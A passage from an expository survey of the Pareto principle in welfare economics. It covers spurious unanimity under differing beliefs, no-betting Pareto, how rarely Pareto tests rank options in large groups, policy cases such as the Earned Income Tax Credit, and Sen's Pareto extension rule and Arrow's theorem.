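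A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on what "utility" includes. Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness like any other taste. If people care whether punishments fit the crime, they may not be indifferent between the two legal systems, and the first could be better on utility alone. Other people want utility to include less. In an example of Sen's, person 1 gains at person 2's expense, either because the government redistributes money from the richer person 2 or because it allows person 1 to torture person 2 for pleasure. If both changes move their utilities from (4, 10) to (8, 7), a welfarist has to score the two outcomes equally. But if sadistic pleasure doesn't count, torture leads to (4, 7), and someone who thinks it worse than redistribution is following the Pareto principle with a different measure of utility.

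The proof also works with wellbeing in place of preference satisfaction. It then shows that anyone whose scores give weight to preferences beyond their effect on wellbeing must sometimes favour a situation in which everyone's wellbeing is lower. So the proof gives no reason to choose one version over the other. It doesn't apply directly to a Pareto-only rule, which produces no scores, but it does affect anyone who wants to score options by fairness in order to rank the pairs that the rule leaves unranked.

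### People whose choices conflict

On Sunday evening the smoker chooses a week without cigarettes, and on Monday morning she chooses to smoke. To apply the preference version, we need to know which she prefers. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal article 2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a version that doesn't require an answer. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the setting that may affect a choice but should not affect its evaluation, such as the time of the choice, the order of a list, and which option is labeled "status quo". Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if, under every condition that counts, the person never chooses y when x is available.

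The smoker's choices conflict, so neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other. Some would trust Sunday's choice because she made it away from temptation, and others would trust Monday's because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is at hand. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle which to trust. They also describe someone who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but takes nothing when there are thirty, so taking strawberry jam and taking nothing are unranked too.

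The relation has no cycles, but it need not be transitive. Suppose someone offered two options at a time chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chooses a when all three are available. Then a is unambiguously chosen over b, and b over c, but a and c are unranked because each is sometimes chosen when the other is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion ranks more pairs than any other that never overrules a person's choices.

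In simple cases the criterion amounts to a Pareto test within one person. If someone has consistent preferences in each setting, and could face any set of options in any setting, x is unambiguously chosen over y exactly when each of the person's "selves", one for each setting, prefers x. For a group, the test therefore requires all the selves of all the people to agree. Three people with two settings each have six rankings, and one dissenting ranking leaves a pair unranked. In the earlier example with options a to d, all three people ranked d last, so a dominated d. If person 3 chooses d whenever it is the default, a no longer dominates d.

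This matters especially for a Pareto-only rule, because the baseline is often the default. People who stick with what they have will sometimes choose the baseline over an option they would pick if neither were the default, and one such person is enough to block the change. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude choices that people make when confused or manipulated, which would rank more pairs. But the analyst then has to justify each exclusion, and whether to exclude Monday's cigarettes is the question the criterion was supposed to avoid.

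### What each version costs

The wellbeing version needs someone to judge what is good for people. One official may think a good life consists of pleasure, while another may include knowledge, health or friendship, and they will reach different verdicts on the same change. Bernheim finds serious conceptual difficulties both in measuring wellbeing directly and in inferring it from people's choices. The wellbeing version still needs no comparisons between people, but it gives an official the power to approve a change that everyone affected opposes, on the ground that it is good for all of them. John Stuart Mill objected to this kind of power, writing that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him.

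The preference version leaves that decision to the people affected, who usually know more about their own lives than an official does. But it gives weight to whatever they want, including the envious resident's wish that his neighbours stay poor. It also treats a mistaken preference for the flat with lead pipes as proof of a gain.

Counting only people's informed preferences about their own lives avoids the worst problem with each measure. The farmer who disapproves of felling loses his veto, and the ascetic's choices about her own consumption still count. But someone still has to decide which objections are personal, and people can disguise their reasons. A resident who dislikes foreigners may oppose a hostel next door by complaining about noise. If the hostel really is noisy, the resident also has a personal objection. A vote doesn't help, because, as Dworkin noted, it doesn't separate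 the personal part of a preference from the external part.

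## Checking unanimous support that rests on conflicting beliefs

Sometimes everyone supports a change only because they disagree about what it will do. In such cases, a Pareto test based on people's expectations can be misleading.

A change is an *ex ante* Pareto improvement if, before anyone knows how it will turn out, it raises at least one person's expected utility and lowers nobody's. (Expected utility is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) A change is an *ex post* Pareto improvement if it turns out to have made at least one person better off and no one worse off.

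Suppose a homeowner pays £300 for a year's fire insurance. Both sides expect to gain, because the homeowner is glad to be rid of the risk and the insurer takes in more on average than it pays out. But if the house doesn't burn down, the homeowner is £300 poorer, and if it does, the insurer loses far more. The contract is an improvement ex ante, but someone loses ex post whatever happens. A rule that required every possible outcome to be a Pareto improvement would forbid insurance, along with most investments and most surgery. So anyone who wants to allow these things has to judge at least some changes ex ante and decide whose probabilities to use. The obvious choice is to let each person use their own.

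*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show the problem with unanimous support that rests on conflicting beliefs. Two gentlemen agree to fight, although either can back out. Each values winning at +1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each gives himself an 85 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = +0.10. Both prefer to fight, so the duel is a Pareto improvement ex ante. But they can't both have an 85 percent chance of winning. If they agreed that each had a 50 percent chance, each would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and neither would fight.

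Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler credit Howard Raiffa with a similar example from 1968, in which a group of experts all prefer one option, but averaging their utilities and their probabilities favors another. In the duel, the average of the two men's utilities is −2 whoever wins, so by averaging, not dueling is better whatever the probabilities. In their 2004 paper, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude only that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

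### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2016, Mongin calls unanimous support that rests on conflicting beliefs *spurious unanimity*. In his main example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods, people and techniques that the old way of life, which they consider backward, will disappear. The other group treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to leave it intact while making daily life a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but if the first group is right, the second will lose the way of life it most wants to keep.

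Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to approve anything. The reasons behind the preference might, but here they conflict. The groups disagree about what the bridge will do and about which result would be good, and the two disagreements cancel out, so all the groups support the bridge. To approve it, an observer has to side with one group's reasons, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between them.

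Mongin shows that, under the standard theory of rational choice, if two people assign different probabilities to the same events and rank some pair of results in opposite ways, they will agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many pairs of options. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from politics. Supporters and opponents of an amendment may all vote to decide it by a two-thirds rule, because each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it.

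Mongin also applies the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect, sentimentalists want only the second, and each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. Mongin would discount their agreement too, but this seems to go too far, because neither group is mistaken about what the bridge will do. Since each district wanted only one of Rae's two public works projects, the same reasoning would also count against that package, which gave both districts +3.

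### Requiring a belief that everyone could share

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by restricting the Pareto principle to *lotteries*, options for which everyone agrees how likely each result is. They require society to be indifferent between two lotteries if every individual is. They prove that this holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to one, and society's utilities are a weighted sum of individuals' utilities.

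Such averaging can fail without the restriction. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in the 1990s, showed that if people's beliefs differ, a society that maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must adopt one person's beliefs or tastes as its own, which makes that person a kind of dictator. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that this problem remains even if society can treat people's beliefs much more flexibly.

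The men disagree about who is likely to win the duel, so it does not count as a lottery, and the restricted condition doesn't require society to endorse it. Someone who wants to avoid comparing people can adopt the restriction without weighting their utilities.

However, people can agree on a probability and all be wrong. Mongin imagines an urn in which, say, 5 percent of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then reports a 5 percent chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who had drawn a black ball would think an even number likely, since the other ball was probably black too and zero is even. Both must therefore have drawn white, making the number two, but averaging their reports still gives an even number a probability of 5 percent. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection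 to the 2004 condition, which can require society to follow preferences that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. This is a good reason to let people compare what they know before counting their support. If the two people at the urn hear each other's estimates, both can work out the answer.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a condition that people can meet while still disagreeing about the odds. A change passes if:

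1. everyone whom it could affect prefers it, given their own beliefs; and
2. there is at least one set of probabilities under which, if they all held it, they would all still prefer it.

Nobody has to hold the common belief in the second requirement. In the duel, let *p* be the probability that the first man wins. He gains only if *p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must be above 5/6. His opponent gains only if (1 − *p*) − 5*p* > 0, so *p* must be below 1/6. No value of *p* satisfies both conditions, so the duel fails the second requirement.

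A bet on the oil price fails for a similar reason. One investor thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and another thinks the chance is 1/3. If each bets a dollar, both expect to end up with about $1.33. But the bet only moves money between them, so under any shared belief one investor's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

The condition does allow people to share risks. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose an initial $1 million if it fails. She won't risk her own money, so Barry puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes thinks the chance of success is 90 percent. Barry thinks it is 30 percent, but he still expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would expect to gain under any shared probability of success above 1/6, so the deal meets the condition.

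A regulator can check the second requirement without knowing anyone's beliefs, because the check uses only how much each person values each possible result. But the verdict also depends on which results the regulator lists. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have 2 to invest in a joint venture. Abigail is certain of an outcome that pays her 3 and Bart nothing, and Bart is certain of one that pays him 3 and her nothing. In a third outcome, which both consider impossible, each receives 4. The venture passes because both would invest if they thought the three outcomes equally likely. The 2014 paper defends this verdict by arguing that at least one of them must be wrong, so both may be wrong about the third outcome too. But it acknowledges that adding an outcome of "eternal bliss" for everyone could get any bet approved. The duel would also pass if the list included a reconciliation that both duelists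 valued highly enough, however unlikely it was.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter condition that avoids this by requiring everyone to prefer the change under each person's actual beliefs. By Abigail's beliefs Bart is certain to lose his 2, so the venture fails the condition, and adding outcomes that nobody considers possible doesn't change that. The disadvantage is that someone has to find out what people believe, and people who want the deal may misreport their beliefs.

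| Condition | Duel | Oil bet | Start-up | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person gains by their own beliefs | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Restricted to agreed probabilities | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |
| No-betting | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Everyone gains by each person's beliefs | fails | fails | passes | fails |

### When people share a range of probabilities

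All these conditions assume that each person has a precise probability for every outcome. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting definition might be too narrow for people without precise probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find that such people can agree spuriously even if they all consider the same probabilities plausible.

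In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, which gives both of them 0, with a reform. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in state A, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in state B. Both think the probability of state A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and each judges one policy at least as good as the other only if its expected utility is at least as high at every probability in that range. At 0.8, the reform gives Ann an expected 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = +10, so she doesn't judge the status quo at least as good. Neither does Bob, because the reform gives him +10 at 0.2. But they rely on opposite ends of the range, and at any single probability their expected utilities under the reform add up to −40.

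The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply here, because neither politician judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. The spurious agreement matters under the principle's negative counterpart, which Kurata and Nakamura call the *Pareto\* principle*: if nobody judges x at least as good as y, society shouldn't either. They prove that when tastes are diverse enough and people share a range of probabilities rather than a single one, society can satisfy this principle only by giving weight to just one person's tastes. A Pareto-only rule would keep the status quo, since it requires people to judge the reform better. An official would make the mistake in the example by approving reforms whenever nobody judged the status quo at least as good.

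Kurata and Nakamura's remedy, a *common-taste condition*, applies the Pareto\* principle only when everyone ranks the two options' possible results the same way. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so that it breaks even if state A has a probability of 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, and since they rank the results the same way, society shouldn't say so either. Danan and colleagues had introduced the corresponding restriction on the ordinary Pareto principle in 2016. That restriction excludes the duellists' agreement, because they rank the results in opposite ways, but it also excludes Agnes and Barry's, because failure costs Barry money and costs Agnes nothing.

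### When someone will lose but nobody knows who

Even when everyone agrees on a precise probability, ex ante Pareto can favour a change that is certain to leave someone worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two boys who will go blind unless a stranger treats them. She can give both a safe medicine or both a risky one. On a scale where full sight is worth 1, the safe medicine leaves each boy at 0.8. The risky one leaves one boy at 1 and the other at 0.65, with each boy equally likely to get the better result. The risky medicine therefore gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825, so it is an ex ante Pareto improvement on the safe one. It also passes the no-betting condition, since the boys face the same agreed odds.

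Teresa, however, gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If she knew that Adam would end up at 0.65, she would choose the safe medicine, because sparing him that loss matters more to her than giving Bill full sight. She would make the same choice if she knew that Bill would be the one to lose. So she already knows what she would choose with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that rationality requires her to choose it now, since she lacks only the name of the boy who will lose.

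The reply is that both boys' prospects still improve. Teresa can tell each boy that she weighed a 50 percent chance of gaining 0.2 against a 50 percent chance of losing 0.15, just as a guardian who cared only about him would. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that a guardian does the job better with more information, and that if each boy had a fully informed guardian, one of the two guardians would object.

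Their argument is persuasive for someone who shares Teresa's concern for the worse off. But it depends on comparing one boy's loss with the other's gain. Someone who rejects such comparisons couldn't rank the two medicines even with full information, because each boy would do better with a different one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that having had an equal chance of full sight might make the result less unfair to the boy who loses, which could be enough to favour the risky medicine.

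Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. They agree that a doctor acting for one patient shouldn't recommend a test that is likely to do her more harm than good. But they think public officials have a further duty to those who will end up worst off, and could meet it by moving money from other services to make screening less burdensome.

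Whether everyone's prospects improve can also depend on how the decision-maker identifies people. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani describes a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. If the doctor gives the full dose to whoever arrives first, and each is equally likely to do so, Alice and Belinda can each expect 5, which is better than the 4 from splitting it. Then the receptionist calls to say that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is running late. The doctor doesn't know which of them is Alice, so Alice and Belinda can still expect 5 each. But Ms Smith can expect 10 and Ms Jones 0, so when the doctor identifies the same two patients by surname, giving the dose to the first arrival is not a Pareto improvement on splitting it.

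Mahtani favours counting a change as an ex ante improvement only if it passes under every way of identifying the people affected. Teresa could identify the boys as the one who would do better under the risky medicine and the one who would do worse. The boy who would do worse gets 0.65 instead of 0.8, so the risky medicine fails. But the same requirement would block some ordinary insurance. If two neighbours know that exactly one of their houses will flood, and agree to share the cost, "the neighbour whose house stays dry" is certain to lose from the agreement.

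## Estimating how often the test will give an answer

Anyone who plans to rely on a Pareto test needs a rough idea of how often it will rank the options. This is easiest to calculate when people's preferences are independent of one another.

Suppose each of *n* people is as likely to prefer option x as option y, whatever the others think. The chance that they all prefer x is (1/2)^*n*. The chance that they all prefer y is the same, so one option dominates the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^*n*, or 2^(1−*n*). That is 1 in 4 for three people, 1 in 512 for ten, and about 1 in 520,000 for twenty.

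A Pareto-only rule approves a proposal only if it dominates the baseline, which halves these chances. For ten people, the chance is 1 in 1,024. The chance also depends on how good the baseline is. If each of the ten prefers the baseline to 80 percent of possible proposals, each has a 20 percent chance of preferring a random proposal, and the chance that all ten prefer it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If each prefers the baseline to only 10 percent of proposals, the chance that all ten prefer a random proposal rises to 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

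### When there are many options

The test has more chances to rule options out when there are more of them. Let A(*m*, *n*) be the average number of undominated options when *n* people rank *m* options independently and at random. With one person, that person's favourite dominates every other option, so A(*m*, 1) = 1.

With two people, we can list the options from best to worst for person 1. Only an option higher on the list can dominate one lower down, so the first option always survives. The second survives if person 2 prefers it to the first, which happens with probability 1/2. The third survives if person 2 prefers it to both options above it, which happens with probability 1/3. With ten options, the average number of survivors is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

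The same method works for larger groups. List the options in one person's order. The *i*th option survives if no option above it is better for all the other *n* − 1 people. Among the first *i* options, an average of A(*i*, *n* − 1) are undominated for those other people. The *i*th option is as likely as any of the rest to be one of them, so its chance of surviving is A(*i*, *n* − 1)/*i*. Adding up these chances gives

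A(*m*, *n*) = A(1, *n* − 1)/1 + A(2, *n* − 1)/2 + … + A(*m*, *n* − 1)/*m*.

*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for the chance that a particular option survives. The table shows the average number of survivors.

| People | Survivors out of 10 options | Survivors out of 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
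| 3 | 5.1 | 29 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 157 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 765 |
| 20 | almost 10 | over 999 |

With ten people and ten options, the test eliminates any option in fewer than one in ten cases. In *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, Kelly (2019) studies the rule that selects every efficient option and considers it undesirable "if only because choice sets are often too large".

Adding options helps little when the group is large. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that, with many people and many options, a typical option is likely to be dominated if there are fewer than about ln *m* people, where *m* is the number of options, and likely to survive if there are more. For 1,000 options, the threshold is about seven people. For a group of twenty, the test would need roughly e^20, or 485 million, random options to eliminate about half of them.

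In a somewhat larger group, the test usually eliminates nothing. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, place this second threshold at about 2.885 × ln *m* people, which is twenty people for 1,000 options. Those options form 999,000 ordered pairs. With twenty people, the first option in a pair dominates the second with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so the average number of cases of dominance is slightly below one. Ilienko and Jin also show that the number of dominated options near this threshold approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare events, so there is about a 40 percent chance that none of the 1,000 options is dominated.

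### Criteria count like people

These formulas apply to any set of unrelated rankings, even if they all belong to one person. An engineer who compares bridge designs on cost, weight and lifespan, and refuses to trade one against another, has the same problem as three people with different tastes. When several people each use several criteria, the number of rankings is the number of people times the number of criteria. Suppose a wellbeing test counts people as better off only if none of their health, income and friendships gets worse. Ten people then produce thirty rankings, and if these are unrelated, the probability that either of two options dominates the other is about 1 in 540 million.

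Researchers in optimisation call a problem *many-objective* if it has more than three criteria. Many of their programs generate a set of designs, discard the dominated ones and make variations on the rest. With two criteria, the first round would cut 1,000 random designs to seven or eight. With ten criteria, about 765 would remain, so discarding dominated designs narrows the search much less. Programs for these problems therefore need another way to choose, such as comparing how close each design comes to a target.

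In practice, criteria often conflict. A stronger bridge usually costs more, for example, and people who share a budget often have opposing interests. Such conflicts leave even more options unranked. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses random options in which the total people receive cannot exceed a fixed cap, so a large share for one leaves less for the others. With two people and 1,000 such options, about 55 are undominated on average, compared with 7.5 when the two people's rankings are unrelated.

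### One loser among a thousand

Most serious proposals are better than random ones, but a proposal that affects many people may still be likely to make someone worse off. Suppose a proposal affects 1,000 people, and each has a 99 percent chance of not losing by it. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody loses is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 percent. For an even chance that nobody loses, each person would need a 99.93 percent chance of not losing. The same arithmetic applies to any change that affects many people, including an update to a widely used AI system.

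Errors in measurement make this worse. Suppose a reform harms none of the 1,000 people, but a survey wrongly records a loss for 1 percent of those it covers. The survey will then almost certainly show at least one loser, and anyone who takes it at face value will reject the reform. Surveying more people makes this mistake more likely.

The calculation depends heavily on each person's risk of loss being independent of everyone else's. If the 1,000 people live in ten villages, and everyone in a village gains or loses together, there are only ten separate risks, and the chance that nobody loses is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. So anyone estimating how often the test will approve a change needs to know what causes the losses as well as how common they are. A bad harvest hits a whole village, but side effects from a drug may appear in one person in each village.

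### Shared interests and local effects

People also agree more often than they would if their preferences were decided by coin tosses. If each of ten people independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring the same one of two options, the test ranks the pair about 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for coin tosses. But the chance still falls quickly as the group grows, and with 100 such people it is about 1 in 38,000.

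Indifference can make the test more likely to give an answer, even in a very large group. If a new bench in a town of 100,000 matters to only three residents, the test has a 1 in 4 chance of ranking having the bench against not having it, the same as in a town of three. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, point out that indifference is especially likely when a group assigns objects to its members, because people may not care who gets what as long as their own share stays the same. If two employees in an office of 200 swap desks, the other 198 may not mind.

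The wellbeing version of the test ranks more pairs of this kind than the preference version, because a colleague who merely resents the swap can't block it.

A coarse measure also produces more rankings. Suppose each of ten people rates every option as either acceptable or unacceptable, with even odds. One of two options then dominates the other about 11 percent of the time, because many people give both the same rating. Some of those people may still lose, but by too little to change their rating, so the test ranks more pairs partly because small losses no longer count.

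### Looking for Pareto improvements in government

Actual policies are not random draws, and economists have searched for ones that pass the test. Joseph Stiglitz joined President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers in 1993 and chaired it from 1995 to 1997. In *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, a lecture about that experience, Stiglitz (1998) recalls expecting that economists could at least identify Pareto improvements. By his account, a few proposals met the strict definition, and many more would have hurt only a small, well-defined group. This is one participant's recollection and not a count of proposals, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

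One reform that Stiglitz classes as a Pareto improvement created a simple model pension plan. Employers who adopted it avoided most of the paperwork, so some small businesses began to offer pensions. Unions had wanted stricter rules to ensure fair treatment of workers, but Stiglitz thought those rules had discouraged employers from offering pensions. That may be true of most employers, but it leaves out any worker who might have received better terms from an employer that would have offered a pension even under the stricter rules.

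Another proposal, which failed, would have let private firms pay to expand government-owned hydroelectric plants and sell the extra power at market prices. Existing customers would have kept their current supply at its subsidised price, so the plan passed the test when compared with the present. But some customers may have expected the government to expand the plants itself and sell them the extra power cheaply too, and they would have lost compared with that outcome. They also feared that the plan would draw attention to the subsidy and that a later government would abolish it.

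Stiglitz found other cases where the losers were easier to name. Under Superfund, the US law on cleaning up toxic waste, 12 percent of insurers' spending went on cleanup and 80 percent on legal fees, according to a 1992 study by the research organisation RAND. The Clinton administration negotiated a reform with environmentalists, businesses and insurers, and a House committee approved it by 40 votes to 3. Stiglitz believed that only lawyers would have been worse off, but a strict Pareto test would still have rejected the reform unless someone had compensated them. Congress did not pass it before the 1994 elections, and the coalition behind it then broke up.

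### Policies that repay their cost

A government that spends money on one group normally has to take it from another. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, looked for exceptions among 133 changes in US policy over half a century. For each change, they estimated how much its beneficiaries would be willing to pay for it and divided that by its net cost to the government. The net cost includes later effects on the budget, such as the extra tax people pay if a policy raises their earnings. If the beneficiaries value a policy and the government recovers all the money it spent, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser count the spending as a Pareto improvement.

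The strongest results were for spending on the health and education of children from poor families. Four major expansions of children's health insurance returned an average of $1.78 to the government for each dollar initially spent, and three of the four fully repaid their cost. Most policies aimed at adults did not fully repay theirs, so somebody else had to bear the remaining cost. Each dollar of that net cost generally bought benefits worth between $0.50 and $2.

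Many of the individual estimates are very uncertain. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimate that a 1990 expansion of health insurance for children paid for itself, but their 95 percent confidence interval includes a benefit of only $0.26 per dollar. They also find that studies of children were 3.7 times more likely to be published if they reported a statistically significant benefit than if they found no clear effect. Correcting for this did not change the overall pattern.

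A policy can benefit its recipients on average and still harm some of them, which is the larger problem for a Pareto test. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser acknowledge that their classification assumes every beneficiary values the policy positively. In an experiment called Moving to Opportunity, families in public housing received vouchers and advice to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. Young children earned more as adults, and the extra tax they paid covered the programme's cost. But children who were already teenagers when their families received the vouchers earned no more, or even slightly less. If the move left even one of them worse off overall, the programme was not a Pareto improvement.

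Taxpayers may lose as well. If a government raises taxes to pay for a programme that will repay its cost in thirty years, people who pay now may never get their money back. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser reply that the government could borrow against the future revenue instead. That would protect current taxpayers, but then the policy to test is the programme together with the borrowing. In practice, their method also concentrates on beneficiaries and the government's budget, so it can miss a worker who loses a job to someone the programme helped train.

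They could not classify one large group of policies. In the 1980s and 1990s, US states ran 27 large randomised trials of welfare reform, involving more than 100,000 families. The reforms often offered help with finding work but cut benefits for people who broke the rules. The trials measured employment and government revenue, but did not establish whether the participants as a group gained or lost, let alone whether each of them gained.

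All 133 policies had already been implemented, and researchers had measured their effects, so the share that passed doesn't show how often an untried proposal would pass.

### Checking a whole tax system

Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2023), in *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit*, developed a way to tell whether any small reform of an income tax would be a Pareto improvement. They assume that the government shares any extra revenue equally. A reform then benefits everyone if each person's share is greater than the largest increase in anyone's tax bill.

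To find such reforms, they calculate a number R for each level of income. Suppose the government slightly raises the tax rate in a narrow bracket, which adds a dollar to the bill of everyone who earns more. R is the resulting change in revenue per head, after allowing for people who work less or stop working. It can reveal three kinds of improvement:

- If R is below 0, the tax increase loses money, so a tax cut in that bracket would benefit taxpayers and raise revenue.
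- If R is above 1, the increase raises so much that even people with higher bills would get back more than they paid.
- If R rises between two neighbouring brackets, the government can cut the rate in the lower bracket and raise it in the upper one. Nobody's bill goes up, some people's bills go down, and revenue increases.

Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that if no change to one or two brackets is a Pareto improvement, no small change to three or more brackets is either. So nobody has to check every combination, unlike with Rae's lists of public works.

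They applied the test to the US system of 1974. Many single parents then faced effective tax rates above 70 percent on additional earnings, because their welfare payments fell as they earned more. In the main calculation, which used the rules for single parents with two children in California, R was negative for annual incomes between about $1,500 and $5,400, so a tax cut at those incomes would have paid for itself.

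In 1975, Congress introduced the Earned Income Tax Credit, which cut tax rates by ten percentage points on the first $4,000 of earnings and raised them by the same amount on earnings between $4,000 and $8,000. The credit did not increase the tax bill at any income, but it failed the test because it would have lost revenue that someone would have had to make up. It would have passed the test if single parents' decisions about whether to work had been about 45 percent more sensitive to take-home pay than the main calculation assumes. A 1979 expansion to incomes of up to $10,000 passed the test.

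The best reform available in 1975 would have covered incomes from $1,246 to $10,250. For each percentage-point change in tax rates, it would have raised enough to give each single parent $12.60, or about $71 in 2021 dollars. For single people without children, the best reform would have yielded about one cent per person.

These results cover only the people in the model. The model takes what each person can earn as given, so it leaves out other low-paid workers whose wages might fall when more single parents look for jobs. It also doesn't count the interests of children who would see less of a working parent. The result also depends on who is offered the credit, since the 1975 credit would have passed the Pareto test if the government had offered it only to single parents with one child.

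## Treating unranked options as ties under the Pareto extension rule

In a large group, the Pareto test leaves most pairs of options unranked. Sen's Pareto extension rule fills these gaps in the simplest way, by calling every unranked pair a tie. Under this rule, x is at least as good as y unless y dominates x, meaning that everyone thinks y is at least as good as x and somebody strictly prefers y.

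The ordinary Pareto ordering comes from what Weymark calls the *strong Pareto rule*, under which x is at least as good as y only if everyone thinks so. The Pareto extension rule differs from it only when people's preferences conflict.

| Preferences between x and y | Strong Pareto rule | Pareto extension rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone prefers x and nobody prefers y | x ranks above y | x ranks above y |
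| Everyone is indifferent | tie | tie |
| Some prefer x and some prefer y | unranked | tie |

Suppose two people rank three options from best to worst:

- Person 1: x, z, y
- Person 2: y, x, z

Two people disagree about x and y, and also about y and z, so the extension rule treats both pairs as ties. But both people prefer x to z. If x were as good as y, and y as good as z, then x would be no better than z.

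Treating unranked options as ties can leave everyone worse off if an official takes a tie as permission to move in either direction. For example, if two people each give 3 points to their favourite option, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, x might score (3, 2), y (1, 3) and z (2, 1). Since x ties with y and y ties with z, the official may move from x to y and then to z, which leaves both people a point worse off than they were at x. Each would pay something to return to x, and the official could then repeat the two moves.

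Decision theorists call someone who can lose money in this way a *money pump*. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, identify the property that prevents this, which they call *Suzumura consistency*. A ranking is consistent if it has no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The extension rule produces such a cycle here, because z is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as x, and x is strictly better than z. The strong Pareto rule does not, because it leaves y unranked against both x and z.

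### Arrow's theorem

The extension rule attracted interest despite this defect because it offers a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns methods for turning people's rankings of some options into a single ranking for society. Arrow imposed five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as follows:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method gives a result whatever people's preferences are. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 combinations of rankings, and the method has to handle all of them.
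- *Social ordering*: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences society always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people has more than two options. Majority voting, for example, fails the social ordering condition because it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

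Both Pareto rules give up part of that condition. Arrow first defended it by arguing that society's ranking should reflect rational choice. Buchanan objected in 1954 that this applied a standard for individuals to a group. Arrow later argued instead that transitivity keeps a group's final choice from depending on the order in which it compares the options.

In 1973 the economist Charles Plott showed that this second argument does not require full transitivity. The ranking only has to be complete and *quasi-transitive*, which means that strict preferences are transitive but ties need not be. The extension rule meets this weaker requirement. Suppose x ranks above z, and y ties with both. If a group first compares x with y and y with z, and keeps every option that isn't worse, all three survive. Comparing the survivors then eliminates z and leaves x and y. The group also ends up with x and y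 if it starts with x and z and then brings in y.

But this works only if the group keeps both options whenever they tie. If it drops one each time to save effort, it may drop x in favour of y and then y in favour of z.

### How everyone gets a veto

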